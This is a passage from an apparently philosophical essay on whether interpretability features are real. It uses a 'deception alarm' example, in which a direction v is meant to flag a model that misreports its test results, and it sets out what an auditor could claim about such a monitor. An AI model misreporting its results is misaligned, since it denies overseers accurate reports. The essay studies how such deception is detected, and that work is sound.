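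The philosopher Peter Lipton replied to van Fraassen that scientists use background theories to rank new ones. If they are good at ranking, those background theories must be mostly true, so scientists can't always have been choosing from a bad lot. This is a reasonable defence of physics but a weaker one of interpretability, where researchers have few established background theories and do not agree on how to rank explanations.

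### Posits that researchers gave up

Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that a theory's success is a poor guide to what exists, because scientists have abandoned so many entities that successful theories posited. His examples include phlogiston, the ether and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to carry heat. If most entities posited by successful past theories don't exist, we should expect the same of those posited by today's successful theories.

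Interpretability already has a short record of this kind. Researchers moved from single neurons to directions and then to the latents of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team has since given latents a lower priority. Work from 2025 and 2026 offers alternatives, including small subspaces, groups of latents that together trace a curve, and vectors defined by the words they make a model likely to output.

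This record is less damaging than Laudan's in one respect. When researchers gave up single neurons as the general unit, they did not conclude that the edge detectors they had found in vision networks were illusions, whereas chemists who gave up phlogiston concluded that there was no such thing. So the record gives us little reason to doubt a particular, well-tested finding, but much more reason to doubt any general claim about what kind of thing all features are, including whichever claim researchers favour now.

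### Gravity and E. coli

In *Scientific Ontology* (2017), the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty takes a position between realism and empiricism. He says we should decide whether to believe in an entity by how well we can test for it and how much it explains. People weigh these factors differently and require different amounts of them. He attributes these differences to "stances", which depend on values such as one's appetite for risk, and he holds that no argument can show that one coherent stance is correct. If he is right, two people could agree about every experiment on v and reasonably disagree about whether it is real.

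Strevens (2018), in *Explanation and reality*, objects that explanatory power is not a single quantity that we can weigh separately from the tests. It also matters how many different kinds of explanatory work an entity does. Newton's force of gravity explained a wide range of facts and led astronomers to Neptune in 1846, but it played the same role in every explanation, pulling on objects. Anything that produced the same accelerations could replace it, as Einstein's curved spacetime did.

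The bacterium *E. coli* explains illness, digestion, the DNA found in samples, and the rod shapes visible through a microscope. To explain all of these, it must have a particular size, shape and molecular structure, so only something very much like *E. coli* could take its place. Strevens thinks interventions are valuable for the same reason. They provoke new kinds of behaviour, each of which may require the entity to have another specific property. If so, manipulating something provides good evidence but is not the separate route to belief that Hacking thought it was.

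This distinction applies well to features. A latent that is active on text about coffee and makes the model write about coffee resembles Newton's gravity, because many other directions could do the same, and finding more passages about coffee would not rule them out. The frequencies in the network that does modular addition are more like *E. coli*. They explain the pattern in the embedding, the waves in the neurons' activations, the damage from removing particular frequencies, and the hidden progress before the network's sudden improvement. Another explanation would have to account for all of these, so it would probably include the frequencies under another name.

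Strevens's argument leaves stances a smaller role than Chakravartty gives them. Researchers still have to decide how much varied evidence is enough, but two who disagree about v can ask what other kind of behaviour it should explain, and test whether it does.

### Content as a fiction or a gloss

Some philosophers accept that a system has the internal states its best explanation mentions, but question whether those states represent anything. Mark Sprevak examined the view that neural representations are a useful fiction. On this view, a neuroscientist who says that a group of cells represents the animal's location is speaking as if the brain contained a map, and need not say what would make that literally true. Sprevak also raised a serious objection to this view. Neuroscientists use representations to explain behaviour, and it is hard to see how a fiction could do that.

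Frances Egan's deflationary account avoids this objection by separating a computation from its interpretation. On her account, the internal states and the mathematical function they compute are real, but what the states are *about* is a gloss that the theorist adds to show how the computation helps the system with some task. Dimitri Coelho Mollo regards representation as an idealised model that we borrow from public representations such as maps. The model partly fits brains, so we can use it to learn something true about them. Andrew Richmond defends a realist account of representational explanation in neuroscience, so the question remains open for brains as well.

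*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that many interpretability methods assume networks have representations in a richer sense than anyone has established. An Egan-style account would reduce this problem, because it requires only that v play a certain role in the computation. "Deception" would be our name for what v does in the settings where the company uses the model.

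A company that wants a deception alarm loses less by accepting this than it seems to. The company needs to know whether v is high when the model misreports its test results and low when it summarises a spy novel, and whether changing v changes what the model reports. The gloss is wrong if v does not do all this reliably. If it does, a further fact about what v "really" represents would add little to the alarm's value.

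### Judging features by their use

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should give up the search for one true decomposition. Biologists explain organisms by their organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Similarly, one decomposition of a network may suit controlling its outputs, while another may suit detecting deception. Williams and colleagues would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. One can accept this view and still believe in the parts that a good decomposition names, just as a biologist believes in both cells and organs.

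Some researchers now put more emphasis on use. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its new approach as pragmatic. The team chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable version of it, and tries simple methods before complicated ones, rather than trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. This shows them clearly when a method has failed, and lets them use a direction without deciding whether it is a real unit.

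A measurable version of the problem may leave out what matters. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, saw the success of "naked prediction", which is prediction without any description of what exists, as a challenge to both realists and anti-realists. They still thought such a description had value of its own. Part of that value is practical for someone responsible for a model's safety, because knowing a mechanism can give them a reason to expect the model to succeed or fail in a situation that no test covered.

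### What an auditor could assert

Suppose that an outside auditor has to sign a statement about the deception alarm, and that v has passed every test. The positions would support different statements:

| Position | What the auditor could assert |
|---|---|
| No-miracles realism | The model has a variable for deception, and v measures it. |
| Quasi-representation | Something in the model corresponds to deception. Separate evidence identifies it as v. |
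| Constructive empiricism | The explanation that uses v is right about all outputs, activations and interventions within its scope. |
| Chakravartty | The variable exists, by a standard of evidence that the auditor has chosen and others may reject. |
| Strevens | The variable exists, because it explains several different kinds of behaviour. |
| Fictionalism | It is useful to talk as if the model represented deception. |
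| Egan's deflationism | The model computes with v, and "deception" is a good description of what v does in this setting. |
| Pragmatism | On these tests, the alarm caught a stated share of deceptive answers, with a stated rate of false alarms. |

The empiricist's statement covers as many untested inputs as the realist's, although it sounds cautious. If v later failed on a kind of conversation within the stated scope, both statements would be false. Only the pragmatist's would still be true, because it is only about what happened on certain tests. It would also be the least helpful to a company deciding whether to rely on the alarm next month.

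A company will inevitably rely on its alarm in situations that nobody has tested. Evidence that the model uses one variable for all kinds of deception would be a reason to expect the alarm to work there. But Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that such evidence may not hold in a new setting. Whichever position the auditor holds, the statement should list the kinds of input used in interventions on v and label any claim about other inputs as a prediction.
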